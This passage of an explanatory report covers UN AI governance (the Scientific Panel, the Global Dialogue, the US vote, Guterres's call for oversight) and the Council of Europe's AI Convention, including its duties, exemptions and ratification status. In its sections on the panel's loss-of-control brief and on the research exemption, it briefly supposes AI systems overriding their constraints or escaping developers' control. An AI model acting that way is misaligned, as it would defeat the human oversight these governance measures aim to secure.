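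Governments also dropped one of the Dialogue's proposed purposes. As part of its plan for early warning, the Advisory Body had wanted states to use the Dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their capacity to respond. The Dialogue's seven listed topics include safe AI, human rights and open-source models, but not incidents. A government can still raise an incident under safety, but no one is responsible for collecting reports.

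The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. These contributions must be public, which is a sensible safeguard because some possible donors develop AI.

### The Scientific Panel and the American vote

The Assembly designed the selection process to balance expertise and politics. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people, no more than two of whom could share a nationality or institution. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees could not serve.

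More than 2,600 people applied. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, according to Inquirer Plus, and Guterres announced his nominees on 4 February 2026. They came from opposing countries, including Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to the IISD, a Canadian think tank.

The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members to three-year terms on 12 February, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States had requested the vote, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* from UNRIC, a UN information centre. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the request, according to the United Nations.

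The American position clearly changed. Under President Biden, the United States said in October 2024 that it was "pleased to have joined consensus" on the Pact. In August 2025 the Trump administration still let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, though it was willing to demand votes on texts it disliked and did so the same day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Six months later it opposed the panel that resolution 79/325 had created.

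The American delegate gave two main reasons. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The first objection does not fit this panel well, because its members summarise existing research, may not prescribe policy and receive no authority from governments. It makes more sense as a warning about what UN bodies might later become. The second objection is stronger. The criteria were public, but the Assembly received exactly 40 names for 40 seats, so governments could only accept or reject the Secretary-General's choices.

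The American vote could not stop the panel, but the panel is weaker without Washington's political support. The Advisory Body had hoped that a panel would narrow the knowledge gap between AI companies and the rest of the world. But the Assembly gave it no power to demand information from companies, many of the most important of which are American, so the panel depends on published research and what companies choose to share.

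### The first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that governments need evidence to govern AI well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear.

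The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, child safety, and the management of AI systems. In September 2026 the panel followed it with a thematic brief on losing control of AI agents. The Assembly had not mentioned loss of control in either of its 2024 resolutions, and the experts surveyed that year had ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The brief brought the subject into the UN's regular work on AI, which is useful even though the panel can't recommend rules.

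The panel had its warning ready just in time for the first full Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments had held a launch meeting in New York in September 2025. The Advisory Body had proposed modest bodies partly because the UN could create them quickly, but the Geneva meeting came almost 22 months after that proposal.

Under the Assembly's rules, the outcome of each Dialogue is a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate the summary and it is not binding, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. This format lets the co-chairs record a disagreement without asking every delegation to approve the wording, but it also means that governments made no joint commitment in Geneva to act on the panel's warning.

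The second Dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027. Afterward, its co-chairs are to hold talks among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will contribute to a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

Guterres has asked for more than this timetable provides. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Scientific Panel can supply evidence for this framework and the Global Dialogue can host discussions, but neither has a mandate to oversee governments or companies. Member states would have to create that role, and the United States has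 already voted against a panel with far less power.

The one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, early in the session in which governments review the Compact. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be able to press his case as Secretary-General.

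## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

UN members kept all their 2024 texts on AI non-binding, but the Council of Europe had been preparing a treaty since 2019. According to its summary of the Convention, it set up a committee that year to study whether a treaty was feasible. A successor committee began drafting in 2022, with instructions to write a binding text of general principles that was also "conducive to innovation".

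All 46 member states negotiated the text, together with the EU and 11 other states. Five of the 11 were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

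The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The signatories that day were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. De La Feld (2024), in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*, reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, celebrated by writing that the EU's AI Act "goes global".

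That was an overstatement. The AI Act regulates companies directly, while the Convention is a framework treaty, which sets general duties for governments and leaves most of the detail to national law or later agreements.

### What the Convention requires

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. The drafters used the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023, so that international texts would use the same terms. The definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

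The Convention covers activities involving an AI system from design to retirement, but only if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is meant to make governments apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, and it creates no new human rights.

For this reason, many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. A government that considers its current laws sufficient need not pass new ones. The explanatory report also allows governments to use administrative guidance and other measures that are not legally binding. Two parties could therefore comply with the same article while giving people very different protection.

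The Convention has seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- accountability and responsibility for harm
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, for example through test environments that a regulator supervises.

The first five principles require each party to have measures in place. The last two are weaker, since parties must promote reliability only "as appropriate" and are called on, not required, to make supervised testing possible.

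The articles on remedies are more specific. Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to help decide on welfare claims and rejects an applicant. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, to the applicant. The information must be sufficient for the applicant to contest the decision, and the applicant must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

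People have a right to enough information to contest a decision only if an AI system made or "substantially informed" it. Each party decides what that phrase means and which effects on human rights are significant. An agency could therefore argue that its staff made the decision and only used the system for advice.

People should also be told when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human, for instance when they use a chatbot on a government website. The explanatory report recommends human review of decisions that affect human rights. It adds that, where appropriate, systems should have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to their human operator. This recommendation comes closer to addressing the loss of control of AI than anything in the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024. But it appears only in the explanatory report,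 which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

### Managing risks and checking compliance

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. How strict the measures are depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm.

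Governments and companies can use a method called HUDERIA for these assessments, but it is guidance and adds no duties to the treaty. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a further part of the method in November 2025, a set of structured questions for analysing a system's context and risks, according to *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (Council of Europe, 2025).

Each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore examine a use such as facial recognition in public places, decide to allow it and still comply. The March resolution went further by calling on states to stop using certain systems, but that call was not binding.

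Each party must give one or more independent bodies the power and resources to oversee domestic compliance. These may be existing bodies, such as data protection authorities, and may sit within a government department if they are sufficiently independent.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of every party, handles follow-up at the international level. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The Conference can discuss problems, propose amendments and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the treaty provides for no penalties.

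The treaty's enforcement is weak, but still stronger than that of the two General Assembly resolutions. Each party would have to report what it had done, and other parties could question the report. The effect of this will depend largely on how detailed the reports are. The Conference of the Parties has yet to decide that because it can't meet until the treaty is in force.

### The choice on private companies

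The Convention imposes duties on its parties, not on companies. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a ministry hires a contractor to run an AI system, for example, the party must apply the same rules as if the ministry ran the system itself.

Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, including most of what AI companies do. Each party must address the risks from this activity, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later.

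Three signatories had made declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

When Norway signed the treaty in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk-management rules, to private companies. Once Norway becomes a party, its law will have to give rejected applicants the same kind of remedy against a private bank as against a public agency, provided that the AI system involved significantly affects human rights.

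The EU also chose to apply these chapters, but through its AI Act. Its May 2026 declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there, and adds that other EU laws may contribute. A company that already follows EU law therefore faces no separate rules under the Convention. The treaty also allows EU members to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as this does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

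By joining the Convention, the EU has therefore mainly promised the other parties that it will keep protections it had already made law. It can still amend the AI Act, as long as the Act and its other laws together meet the Convention's general duties.

Ukraine chose the second option when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any. According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation, so a party might rely partly on a code of conduct that companies choose to follow. Ukraine must still address the risks, but other governments cannot tell from the declaration how it plans to do so.

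The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had made no declaration and can wait until they ratify to make one. It is therefore unclear how far the treaty would apply to most of the world's largest AI companies, even if all these governments ratified it.

### National security, defence and research

The Convention has three exemptions, which differ in scope.

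A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual-use" systems, which have both security and other uses, when they are used for non-security purposes.

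The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so a treaty on military AI would have been hard to reconcile with it.

The third exemption covers research and development on systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties should still share information about risks that emerge in research. Once a system becomes available, the Convention applies in principle to its design and development as well.

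The research exemption makes sense for a university experiment that affects no one outside the laboratory. It is harder to apply to a company that trains a powerful model and uses it internally for months before release. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so governments might disagree about whether internal use counts. A dangerous model could cause harm before its release, for instance if someone stole it or it escaped its developers' control.

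### The objections and the negotiators' answer

In early 2024, before the text was final, a coalition of civil society organisations and academics urged the negotiators to cover companies and public authorities equally and to reject broad exemptions for national security and defence. They feared that governments, if given the choice, would leave companies largely free of binding rules, and that they would cite security to avoid scrutiny of surveillance.

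The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' handling of personal data, also warned in March 2024 that such general provisions would lead governments to apply the treaty in different ways. It was concerned, too, about the treaty's limited reach over private companies. Representatives of the Supervisor had been part of the EU's delegation to the talks.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who contributed to the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the negotiators had "watered down" the treaty into broad principles. She also questioned whether anyone could enforce obligations with so many caveats.

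The negotiators answered that this flexibility kept non-European states in the treaty. The United States, home to many of the largest private companies, might have stayed out if the text had required every party to regulate companies in the same way. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise concludes that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. The drafters also expected parties that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approaches over time.

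The treaty permits only one reservation, which the explanatory report also links to the goal of attracting as many parties as possible. A federal state may limit its obligations where its constitution gives its states or provinces the power to act. The central government remains bound, but it only has to encourage the regional governments to act.

The critics are right that a treaty on AI and human rights should cover private employers, banks and AI developers as fully as public agencies, because companies' systems can do the same damage to people's rights. A party that relies on voluntary measures for companies gives people much less protection than Norway has promised.

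The objection to the national security exemption is also serious, although existing human rights law still applies. People in Council of Europe states can still take a case to the European Court of Human Rights under the separate European Convention on Human Rights. They lose only the AI treaty's additional protections, such as documentation and risk assessment. That loss matters because people often don't know that a security agency has used AI on them, and so have little chance of bringing a case.

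The negotiators weakened the treaty's rules for every party to attract states outside the Council of Europe, and the evidence so far only partly supports that choice. Five of the 11 non-member states that helped draft the treaty had signed it by October 2026: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None had ratified it, so none was yet bound by its rules. American ratification looks unlikely under an administration that opposes giving international bodies authority over AI.

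### Why the treaty is not yet in force

As of 23 October 2026, the Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent on 11 March (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026). The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

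The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU itself is not a member.

| Signatories on 23 October 2026 | Number | Ratified | Counts towards the five? | Counts towards the three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
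| Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| EU | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

No EU member state has signed separately. The treaty is open to every Council of Europe member, but EU law prevents them from doing so. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules or change their scope, and the AI Act sets such rules on much the same subject. The EU therefore joined for the whole Union, and its declaration applies the Convention, within the EU's powers, to the territories where the EU treaties apply.

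This arrangement avoids 27 different declarations on private companies, but it slows the Convention's entry into force. The EU's 27 members together supply one ratification, which does not count toward the three required from Council of Europe members. Those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

Moldova, Canada and Israel told a Council of Europe committee in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If all three ratified, the treaty would have four ratifications, but only one from a Council of Europe member. It would still need ratifications from two more members, such as Norway and the United Kingdom.

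The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, which starts with the last required ratification. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

Some websites have wrongly reported that the Convention has already entered into force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would do so on 1 November 2025. None of the three had ratified it by October 2026, and France had not signed it.

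The delay also prevents the treaty from spreading beyond the states that drafted it, because the Council of Europe can't invite other countries to join until the Convention is in force. Egypt and South Korea, which can't join yet, have asked for observer status on the committee that promotes the treaty, and their representatives called the Convention a valuable reference for AI governance.
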